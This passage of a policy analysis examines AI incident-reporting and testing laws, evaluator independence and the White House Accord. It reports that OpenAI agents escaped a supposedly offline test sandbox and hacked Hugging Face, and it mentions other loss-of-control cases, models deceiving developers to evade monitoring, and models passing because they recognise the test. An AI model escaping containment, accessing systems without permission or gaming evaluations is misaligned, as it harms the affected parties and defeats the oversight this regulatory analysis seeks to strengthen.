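The EU comes closest to requiring shared testing. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the providers it covers to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

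Each company picks its own evaluators under the code, so the results may not be comparable across companies. But the Act lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and demand the access needed. If the Office used this power in the same way on every large developer, it would be a common evaluator with legal backing.

California requires much less. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

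New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The law now defines large developers by their revenue instead of their computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York kept its shorter deadline for incident reports, and a new state office will have the power to make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office may therefore be able to adjust some requirements without new legislation.

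Illinois goes further on outside checks. Tam reports that it will require annual independent audits. These compliance audits establish whether a company met its obligations, but they do not test whether its models are dangerous.

The state laws also provide for little sharing of incident information between developers. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. SB 53's reporting rules don't provide for sending them to other developers, who will instead get an annual summary of all the incidents with the companies' identities removed. A developer whose agents had the same fault as a competitor's might wait a year to read about it, possibly in terms too general to act on.

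### Whether the laws covered the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material related to the test. Hugging Face's investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

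Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether state law required OpenAI to report the breach, and concluded that it arguably did not. The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, although New York's duty had not yet begun. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
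- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

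The first three require actual harm on a larger scale than the breach caused. The fourth is harder to judge because, although the agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, it was not clear in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. Arnold and Llerena think the final condition would be the hardest to meet, because a break-in that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of the mass harm in the definition.

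California's legislators chose this narrow definition deliberately. A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* may have led readers to expect more, because it includes autonomous cyberattacks among the incidents companies must report. SB 53 generally covers such an attack only if it kills, injures or causes damage on a huge scale.

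The EU's rules may have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Hugging Face breach does not clearly fit any of these. The code, which OpenAI has signed, more clearly covers it, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued that the Act concerns models on the EU market, whereas the agents ran mainly on an unreleased model.

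Most of these arguments would not have arisen under the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) draft rule that developers report any unauthorised entry into someone else's system. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials often need a report to find out whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on those facts.

Even a clear duty to report would have produced little new information. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. New York will require the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. OpenAI's announcement had already covered most of this, but outsiders still did not know how secure the test environment had been, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape, or whether earlier incidents had given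 it any warning.

Arnold and Llerena would give authorities the power to demand such details and investigate. A company could send a minimal notice at first and a full account after dealing with the incident, so that reporting doesn't interfere with the emergency response. They also object to state laws that restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, because federal agencies are usually better placed to act on threats to national security.

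California's deadline also starts only when a developer discovers an incident. A reporting law will favour the companies that make the least effort to find incidents unless it also requires developers to keep logs and search them.

### Filings and enforcement so far

The public cannot yet see how many incidents developers have reported to California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the definition of an incident is so narrow, the number could easily be zero, and a low number would be poor evidence that the models were safe.

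*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Rules written too early may not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to produce the evidence legislators lack. It relies on developers, who know most about the technology, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies a role in checking those disclosures.

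Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They also think California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state still has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how to sort incoming reports. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in these decisions: one writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and one adviser at OpenAI.

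*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other powers to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI had by then publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but had told his investigators about more than 80. Not all of the cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If the figures are right, the investigation uncovered at least 53 cases that OpenAI's public reports had left out. It may have missed others, since the state also accuses the company of stonewalling, according to KPBS's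 *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

The state's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, come from general laws that apply to any business. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of 80 cases as one violation, each defendant would pay $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger sum. The state also wants an order to stop the conduct, which could affect OpenAI's research far more than the penalties.

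OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The objection has some merit, because a company that had searched its logs less thoroughly would have had fewer cases to admit to investigators. If other developers conclude from the lawsuit that searching their logs is dangerous, enforcement will have made reporting worse. The state could reduce that risk by investigating several developers in the same way.

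### Plans that would require more

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and build a way to shut their models down. Several of those developers had fiercely opposed the bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 followed as a compromise. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Newsom ordered state agencies to reconsider some of the measures he had vetoed.

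The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. They would have the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would have to report a wider range of incidents, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

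None of this is law, but Newsom has recently signed two bills that would support it. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. If the legislature also made testing compulsory, every developer doing business in California would have to use recognised testers working to common standards, which would amount to a shared testing scheme.

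According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), Australia's plan of 10 November would require frontier developers to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from Australia's AI Safety Institute.

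On the same day, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. One was to consider a rule that misaligned behaviour (conduct the developer did not intend) and cyber incidents involving agents must be reported within a set time. Such a rule should cover both the Medicare incident and the Hugging Face breach.

It is less clear whether Australia will offer limited-use protection in return. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended expanding such protections, but the plan did not mention them. The review recommended only that the government explore them and consider changing the criminal law for serious misconduct. Developers may have to prepare for heavier penalties before they know what protection they will get.

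Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports, tests before release or ways to shut models down, but Tam reports that none had become law by November. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is one of the closest to compulsory shared testing. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

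### Binding the largest companies first

A law can place more duties on the largest developers than on others. The UK's open banking order of 2017 placed its main duties on the nine largest providers of current accounts. The Competition and Markets Authority issued the order after finding that large, established banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. The nine providers had to let customers share their account data securely with other companies, adopt a common technical standard, and pay for a new body to develop that standard. Smaller banks could choose to use it too.

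The CMA considered Great Britain and Northern Ireland separately, so some of the nine banks were large in Northern Ireland but small in the UK as a whole. An AI law could likewise treat a company as large because of its frontier models even if it had few users.

The order worked even though the CMA could not then fine a bank for breaking it, and could only issue formal directions or go to court. But several of the nine banks missed the first major deadline in January 2018, and the full programme took years longer. AI developers might be slower still, since banks need licences and have long experience of obeying regulators.

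Opting in was also not fully voluntary, because a separate law, based on EU rules, required all banks to give other companies access to payment accounts when customers agreed. A small bank's choice was mostly about which standard to use, so the high uptake of a common standard does not prove that small companies will join a scheme when they have no duty at all.

The running example, which uses invented numbers, gives another reason to expect small developers to join. With legal and commercial protections in place, each small developer gains by joining once the large one has, even if no other small one does. A law requiring only the large developer to join would therefore give the eight small ones reason to follow. Together, the small developers would gain $104 million a year and the large one would lose $25 million, for a net gain of $79 million across all nine companies.

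The large developer would be right to complain that the law made it take a loss for its competitors' benefit. The legislature could set the small members' fees high enough to cover that loss. A law would also stop each small member from leaving the others to pay.

SB 53 uses thresholds rather than a fixed list of companies, which would soon be out of date. It requires a state department to recommend each year whether to change the thresholds. It also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the thresholds by splitting itself up. However, a laboratory with a very capable model and little revenue would not count as large, so it would have to report incidents but not publish a safety framework.

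### How much a fine adds

In the invented example, the large developer would lose $25 million a year by joining a voluntary scheme with the protections in place, and $80 million without them. Now suppose a law requires it to join and buyers apply no pressure. The maximum fines below resemble those in California and the EU, but the developer's turnover and the chances of a fine are invented.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Expected penalty | Net gain with protections | Net gain without them |
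|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | −25 | −80 |
| Fine of $1 million, 50% chance | 0.5 | −24.5 | −79.5 |
| Fine of 3% of $20 billion turnover, 10% chance | 60 | +35 | −20 |

The $1 million fine makes almost no difference. Even if the developer were certain to pay it every year, joining would still leave it $24 million worse off than staying out. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. With the protections in place, a yearly chance of just over 4% of being fined that amount would make joining worthwhile. Without the protections, the chance would have to exceed 13%.

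The protections therefore still matter when participation is compulsory. If Australia introduces heavy penalties without protecting reports, large developers may decide that hiding an incident is less risky than reporting it. The regulator would then have to spend more on detecting incidents.

Higher fixed fines would help only a little. The first version of New York's law allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. At a 50% chance, even the $30 million fine would add only $15 million and leave the developer at −$10 million. California's maximum fine also started at $10 million before legislators cut it.

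Fines for each violation can add up. With a fine of $1 million per violation and a 50% chance of being caught, the developer would break even at 50 violations a year. OpenAI's reported total of more than 80 cases suggests that such numbers are possible, but few if any of those cases would count under SB 53's narrow definition. Widening the definition would therefore increase both the financial pressure and the number of reports.

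Each country is also limited in what it can impose, because a developer can leave. If the large developer's annual profit in a country were only $15 million, it would rather give that up than lose $25 million by joining, however large the fine. A small country can avoid this by adopting rules that developers already follow in a larger market, since complying a second time costs much less.

These calculations assume that the law requires the developer to join the full scheme. A law that only requires reports to an authority can still make joining a voluntary scheme more attractive, because disclosure is no longer an extra cost of joining if the developer has to disclose its incidents anyway. With the protections in place, the developer would then break even by joining, with no penalty needed for staying out. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because telling one office in confidence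 exposes a company less than telling all its competitors.

### Whether the law protects leaders, delays releases or creates conflicts

Critics of SB 53 warned that it would help the companies it regulates. Jacobs reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, thought the bill's approach could slow innovation and concentrate power among the largest companies. The Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, expected it to discourage start-ups.

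These fears look exaggerated under current law. SB 53 places no reporting duties on developers below its computing threshold, and those above it with less than $500 million in revenue need only publish a simple report on each model and report any critical incidents. The objection is more serious for California's new recommendations, which would apply minimum standards to all AI companies and require outside testing. Such testing can cost a small company almost as much as a large one. Limiting compulsory tests to large developers, and letting others use the same testers voluntarily, would remove most of the problem.

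The objection about delay also depends on what the law requires. SB 53 does not make developers wait for approval, and they can publish the required report on the day they release a model. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for relying on disclosure, which leaves room for experimentation and gives legislators information they can use to write better rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both organisations generally favour light regulation, so their support suggests that reporting duties could attract wide political backing.

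Compulsory testing before release takes time, which counts against it. But if every large developer has to wait, a careful one loses fewer sales than it would by waiting alone. A delay required by law also avoids the antitrust risk of a coordinated pause, because it isn't an agreement between competitors. Customers would still wait longer for useful products, and developers in countries without the rule could get ahead. A legislature could limit the delay by giving the evaluator a deadline, provided it also supplied enough staff and access to meet it.

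The third objection is that different governments will impose conflicting rules. Senator Ted Cruz has called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic" and wants to stop states from regulating AI. IAPP reports that the White House has also tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

For incident reports, the conflict is fairly small. California, New York and Illinois define incidents the same way, and a developer that met New York's 72-hour deadline would also meet California's 15-day one. Under SB 53, if California formally recognises a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own, developers can follow that standard instead, and they break state law if they fail to meet it. Congress could therefore create a single national system without abolishing the state laws, as long as it did not lower the standard.

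Conflicts over testing could become much worse. If California, Australia and the EU each required their own evaluator, the same model might go through three sets of tests, and the developer would have to trust three organisations with its secrets. The governments could instead agree on minimum tests and accept results from any evaluator that one of them had approved. A developer would then have one demanding set of tests to pass, and regulators in all three places could compare its results with its competitors'. Confidentiality need not prevent this, since Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows European authorities to share information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

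## Checking that participation is real and the scheme independent

A law, contract or membership rule can oblige a large developer to take part, but the developer may then do as little as the wording allows. Anyone judging a scheme has to find out how much each member has done, which can range from signing a text to acting on findings. Members' own descriptions are poor evidence of this, because a company that opens every model to outsiders for a month and one that opens a single model for an afternoon can both truthfully claim to work with outside evaluators.

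### Five measures of participation

Anyone judging the scheme should ask for the figures below for each developer. An average for the whole scheme is much less useful, because it can look good when eight small members are diligent and a large one does almost nothing.

| Measure | How to count it | A bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frontier models tested | Models that outsiders tested before release or wide internal use, divided by all the developer's frontier models | Anything below 100%, especially if the most capable model is missing |
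| Access given | The weakest access evaluators had to any of those models, and for how many days | A customer account with the filters on, for a few days |
| Days from discovery to report | The median and the longest delay, with the time from event to discovery alongside | Delays beyond the scheme's deadline |
| Reports compared with outsiders' finds | Incidents found by outsiders that the developer had already reported, divided by all those outsiders found | Below about half, or no outside search at all |
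| Findings acted on | Serious findings that the developer fixed and an evaluator retested, divided by all serious findings | A release with serious findings still open and no published reason |

A developer can raise the share of its models that are tested, without testing more models, by shrinking the list of those that count. It might describe a major new model as an update, or leave out models that only its own staff use. The model that entered the Medicare portal would never have appeared on a list of releases. A better list would include every model trained with more than a set amount of computing, and an evaluator could check that list against the developer's computing records.

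The definition of a frontier model also has to be public. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before any wider release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a classified benchmark will determine which models qualify. There may be good security reasons for classifying the benchmark, but outsiders who don't know which models qualify cannot work out what share of them the government has tested.

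Another trick is to submit one version of a model and release another. The evaluator can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the submitted model (a short code computed from its weights) and comparing it with the released model's. If the developer has trained the model further, the evaluator should repeat at least some of the tests.

Developers can easily exaggerate how much access they give. A developer may promise full access but allow few queries, or grant it too close to release for anyone to act on the results. The evaluator should therefore report this measure itself and list anything it asked for but did not get. METR's near-employee access at Anthropic is close to the top of the scale.

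A company can make a delay like OpenAI's in the Medicare case look shorter by keeping an event "under review" and declaring the discovery later. To prevent this, the delay should be measured from when an employee or an automatic alert first flags the event. A company can also meet the deadline with an almost empty notice, so whoever is judging should also ask when the full account arrived.

A company that never searches its logs will have no late reports, so the time from event to discovery matters too. That time may rise sharply when a company first joins a scheme and starts searching its old logs, and such a rise is a good sign.

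Comparing a developer's reports with what others find can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents it has missed or hidden. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake:

**estimated total = developer's reports × outsiders' finds ÷ incidents on both lists**

Suppose a developer reports 30 incidents in a year, and outsiders who have not seen those reports find 10, including 6 of the 30. The developer reported 60% of the incidents the outsiders found, so its 30 reports are probably about 60% of all incidents. That would make the total about 50, with about 20 unreported. The true total is likely to be higher, because the most conspicuous incidents tend to end up on both lists.

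A developer can improve its score on this measure by rushing to report an incident after hearing that an outsider has found it, or by paying the outsider to keep quiet. The scheme should therefore count only reports made before an outsider found the incident, and forbid members from paying outsiders to keep quiet.

According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company reported 27 cases publicly and disclosed more than 80 to investigators. If these figures are right, the public had heard of at most about a third of the disclosed cases. Both figures come from OpenAI, so they show what it allegedly kept from the public, not what it failed to notice.

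A developer can inflate the share of serious findings it acts on by downgrading awkward ones or by training the model to pass the exact test it failed. The evaluator should therefore set the severity and retest with new questions. Even a perfect score means little if the evaluator found only trivial faults. A delayed or cancelled release is more convincing because it costs the company money. OpenAI decided in September to cancel a release, which is evidence of this kind, although it was acting on its own tests.

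An organiser cannot leave the checking to the other members. In the running example, where all the numbers are invented, suppose the large developer joins with legal protections in place but hides half its incidents. The value of what each small member learns falls from $19 million a year to $13 million, against costs of $6 million. Each small member still gains $7 million a year but would gain only $1 million if the large developer left, so it has good reason to say nothing about the hidden incidents.

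### A chemical industry code without outside checks

The American chemical industry ran a similar scheme for years, relying on members' own accounts of their compliance. The industry's reputation had collapsed after several accidents, especially the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. All of its roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, had to adopt the programme.

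King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what to do but set no required results. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure, and a company could arguably satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so.

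King and Lenox tested two opposing theories. Some scholars expected such a programme to work without penalties, because companies would learn from one another, absorb new values and fear embarrassment in front of their peers. Many economists expected it to fail, because poor performers would join to improve their image and members would adopt the codes only on paper.

US chemical plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government, which publishes them, so researchers did not have to rely on the companies' own assessments. King and Lenox found that companies in the programme did not improve their environmental performance faster than others in the industry. They conclude that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

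Companies chose whether to join the association, so members and non-members may have differed in ways that affected how fast they could improve. Non-members also faced public pressure, and some may have copied the members' practices. Lenox later said that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The study is therefore strong evidence that membership was a poor guide to performance, but weaker evidence that the programme achieved nothing.

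King and Lenox warn that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats membership as proof of safety. After an accident, a careless member can point to the programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice. The warning applies to AI because insurers or large customers may reward a developer for belonging to a scheme without asking what it does as a member.

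By 2002 the industry had responded by replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, the Duke Chronicle reports. King has since argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes usually combine pressure from campaigners or governments with impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum for changing the rules.

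### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Outside checks can fail too if the examiner is chosen and paid by the company it examines. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditor measures a factory's pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator.

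The system's formal safeguards were sensible. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants said before the study that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

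Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. They assigned half the plants in each region at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
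- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the agency's.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the study, the agency also took unannounced readings at a sample of these plants. Among them, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

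Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. A separate survey about six months after the last audit also found that average pollution in the treatment group had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

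Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Assigning a company its auditor might achieve little without the repeat readings. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

The reports also went to a regulator that could fine or close a plant. It kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which probably explains why those plants cut pollution the most. An accurate report may change much less if its recipient cannot or will not act on it.

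### Who should choose and pay AI evaluators

The same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer hires its own evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to keep its findings mild, even if nobody asks it to. The results from Gujarat suggest the following rules for a scheme:

- The scheme, not the developer, assigns the evaluator. A developer may object to a candidate, but has to give its reasons in writing.
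- Members pay into a common fund, from which the scheme pays evaluators a fee fixed in advance.
- A second team repeats part of the work, without telling the first team which part.
- Evaluators earn more for accuracy, but not for the number of faults they find.
- Evaluators own no shares in the developers they test and sell them no other services.
- Only the scheme can dismiss an evaluator, and the developer cannot veto publication.

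Some of these need adapting. Random assignment is easy when there are many similar audit firms, but only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model properly. A scheme might draw at random from two or three qualified candidates, or accept that one evaluator will test every developer's models and rely more heavily on repeat checks. With only ten models a year, it would be better to repeat a fifth of the tests on all ten than to repeat every test on two and leave eight unchecked.

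Repeating an AI test is in one way easier than repeating a pollution reading, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But two teams using the same questions can miss the same problems. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, it will probably do so for both teams, so the second team should write some questions of its own.

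The fixed fee has to cover computing and enough skilled staff time. A suspiciously cheap evaluation, like a $200 pollution audit, raises doubts about whether anyone did the work. Free computing and special access to models are also payment if an evaluator can use them for its other research, so the evaluator should disclose them.

Rotating evaluators offers limited protection. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and false reports were still common. In AI, changing evaluators often would waste the months each one spends learning how a developer's systems work. A fixed term of about three years, which the developer can neither shorten nor renew, would protect the evaluator's independence and give it time to build up knowledge.

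California may face these choices soon. Governor Newsom's September order asked experts to consider having a designated verification organisation work inside each frontier company, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Its independence would depend largely on whether the state or the company designates it. Another proposal was to have independent third parties write the companies' safety plans. An organisation that writes a plan should not also audit it, because it would be judging its own work.

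### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a recent test of these measures. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. His administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

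Mark Zuckerberg was the main architect of the accord, according to Semafor and Politico reports relayed in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent other executives a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

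Weeks earlier, in an August call with Trump, Zuckerberg had argued against a regulator modelled on FINRA, according to *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese-language account that draws on Politico. The Accord opens with his side of that argument, in the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

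A scheme whose terms come from the companies it covers needs closer reading than most. Its text can still be useful, even if an opponent of regulation drafted it. Dario Amodei, who wanted more, also signed, and Zuckerberg called it a start.

The document runs to about 300 words. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises its four layers. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for break-ins to other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

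The original text contained no dates or penalties. At a meeting with a federal task force on 3 December, the six companies agreed to some dates, which CNA lists:

| Due by | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
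| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, but companies still face no penalty for missing one. The wording on the board committee is especially weak, since a company could fail to hold the meeting and still claim to have aimed for it. It is also unclear whether all six companies will have the same minimum standards or each will write its own.

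The Accord does poorly on most of the five measures:

| Measure | What the Accord requires |
|---|---|
| Share of frontier models tested | No number or share. The auditor assesses the company's controls and need not test each model before release |
| Access given | Nothing specific |
| Days from discovery to report | No duty to report incidents to anyone outside the company |
| Reports compared with outsiders' finds | No public reports to compare |
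| Findings acted on | The internal team and the board committee must see that problems are fixed, but need not tell outsiders |

Its best feature is the duty to fix problems, which many voluntary commitments leave out. A board committee could also help if its members understand the technology and are willing to delay a profitable release. But the public will have to take the company's word for both, as it did with Responsible Care.

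Each company will hire its own auditor, which is roughly the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so the six sets of results may not be comparable.

The Accord also does not require the companies to share incidents, test results or models with one another. Elon Musk told reporters that the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026), but none of the four layers provides for that. He may have been referring to his own proposal that rival laboratories test one another's models, or loosely describing outside audits.

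The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to exchange lessons. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) cautions that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow development. The companies' lawyers may respond by keeping the agenda vague.

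The invented example helps to explain why six companies signed so readily. If companies share nothing under an accord, the large developer avoids the $90 million a year that disclosure and lost know-how would cost it without legal protections. It might spend at most the $10 million for testing and delay, and probably less if it already has its own safety team. The developer learns nothing about other companies' incidents, but better relations with the White House or a smaller chance of strict legislation could easily be worth $10 million a year.

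A company can meet the first deadline by announcing only that it has "engaged an external auditor", which tells outsiders almost nothing. Once the deadline passes, each company could also publish the auditor's name, who chose the auditor, what the auditor can see and whether it may publish without permission. If all six companies gave their auditors the same minimum tests and let them compare results, the Accord would start to resemble shared testing.

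The government could ask those questions itself. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring. Its report would be due about 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline.

### Keeping the largest members from controlling the scheme

Even if a scheme has good evaluators, its biggest members can run it for their own benefit through their votes, their money, their choice of directors or their control over what it publishes. FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers, has to manage the same risk because its members range from global banks to offices with a few staff.

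Simple voting rules work badly when members differ so much in size. If each of the nine developers in the invented example had one vote, the eight small ones could outvote the large one on everything, which would give it good reason to stay out. If votes were proportional to each developer's share of incidents, the large one would have 60% of the votes and could win every decision alone.

FINRA avoids both problems by reserving seats on its board of governors for firms of different sizes. Firms with up to 150 registered staff elect three governors, firms with 500 or more elect three, and those in between elect one. Some other governors come from the industry too, but governors from outside the industry outnumber all those from within it.

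An AI scheme could have a board of nine, with two directors elected by the large developers, two by the smaller ones and five from outside the industry. The large developers would be heard, but their two directors would need to persuade at least three others to win a vote. The four industry directors together could not outvote the five outsiders. Industry directors should take no part in decisions about their own company or a direct rival, such as which evaluator it gets or whether to suspend it.

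Money can give a company more influence than its votes do. FINRA's fees rise partly with a firm's revenue, so the largest firms pay the most. They cannot easily threaten to withdraw the money, because the law requires them to belong. But an AI developer could leave a voluntary scheme and keep selling its models. If it supplied most of the budget, staff might hesitate to report anything that would make it leave.

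One defence is to cap each member's share of the budget. In the example, if fees followed incidents, the large developer would pay 60% and each small one 5%. A cap of 25% would leave the small ones paying just over 9% each, nearly twice as much, unless a government or foundation made up the difference. It would usually be better to let large members pay more, but to collect several years' fees in advance and refund nothing to a company that leaves. The scheme should also keep fines out of its operating budget, so that its funding does not depend on finding members guilty.

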